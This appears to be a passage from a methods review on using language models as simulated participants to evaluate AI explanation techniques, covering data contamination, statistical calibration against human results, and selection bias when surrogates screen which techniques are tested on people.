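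Hullman and colleagues explain that if a model learned from the studies used to check it, the check will overstate its accuracy on studies it hasn't seen. Developers rarely publish the training data of the largest models, so the safest check uses human studies from after the model's training ended. In a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one of 53 comparisons between models and people used new scenarios.

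Researchers can use some human data to correct a surrogate's errors, an approach that Hullman and colleagues call *statistical calibration*. Suppose that, across thousands of surrogate answers, an explanation raises accuracy by 12 points. On a smaller set of questions that people also answered, the benefit is 11 points for the surrogates and 3 for the people. The surrogates overestimate the benefit by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 8 = 4 points. Under certain assumptions, this estimate is unbiased and more precise than one from the human data alone.

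But this correction requires human results for the technique in question. For an untested technique, researchers would have to borrow the correction from other techniques, and the surrogate's errors might not be the same. They would need to know whether those errors generalise across techniques, which is the same problem they face with the effects themselves. If τ is 0.3, a prediction that a new technique will have the average effect will typically be wrong by about 0.3. If a surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 across techniques after researchers correct for its average error, its predictions will typically be wrong by half as much. If the standard deviation is 0.45, researchers would do better to predict the average effect.

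Researchers could find out which is the case by withholding the human results for whole techniques and having the surrogate predict them, as in the test for statistical models described earlier. None of the studies here has done this with enough techniques to estimate the standard deviation.

### Choosing what to test on people

Kenny and colleagues expect their method to complement user testing, "not to replace" it. They suggest first using surrogates to compare explanations, ideally with several models and several versions of the prompt, and then running pilot studies with people on the most promising explanations. In a study by Poché and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Google's Gemini all ranked the same concept-extraction technique first. The three models could share a bias, however, and the researchers say there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the techniques in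 the same way.

Surrogates can also help find flaws in a study before anyone takes part. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) generate simulated participants with varied backgrounds and look for questions that these participants interpret differently. One draft survey asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted that they could recognise it, so the question partly measured their ability to spot such content. Simulated answers don't have to match real people's to reveal this kind of ambiguity. The same method could show whether "I understand this explanation" means different things to different people.

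Using surrogates to choose techniques can bias conclusions about explanations in general. If a team screens 24 techniques and tests only the top six on people, those six don't fairly represent the 24. Their average benefit will probably be higher than that of the full set, and they will probably differ less from each other, so the team would underestimate τ. It could avoid this by also testing a few techniques chosen at random from the other 18, and giving these more weight in the analysis because each one represents several others. If people did as well with these as with the top six, that would also show that the screening had not worked.
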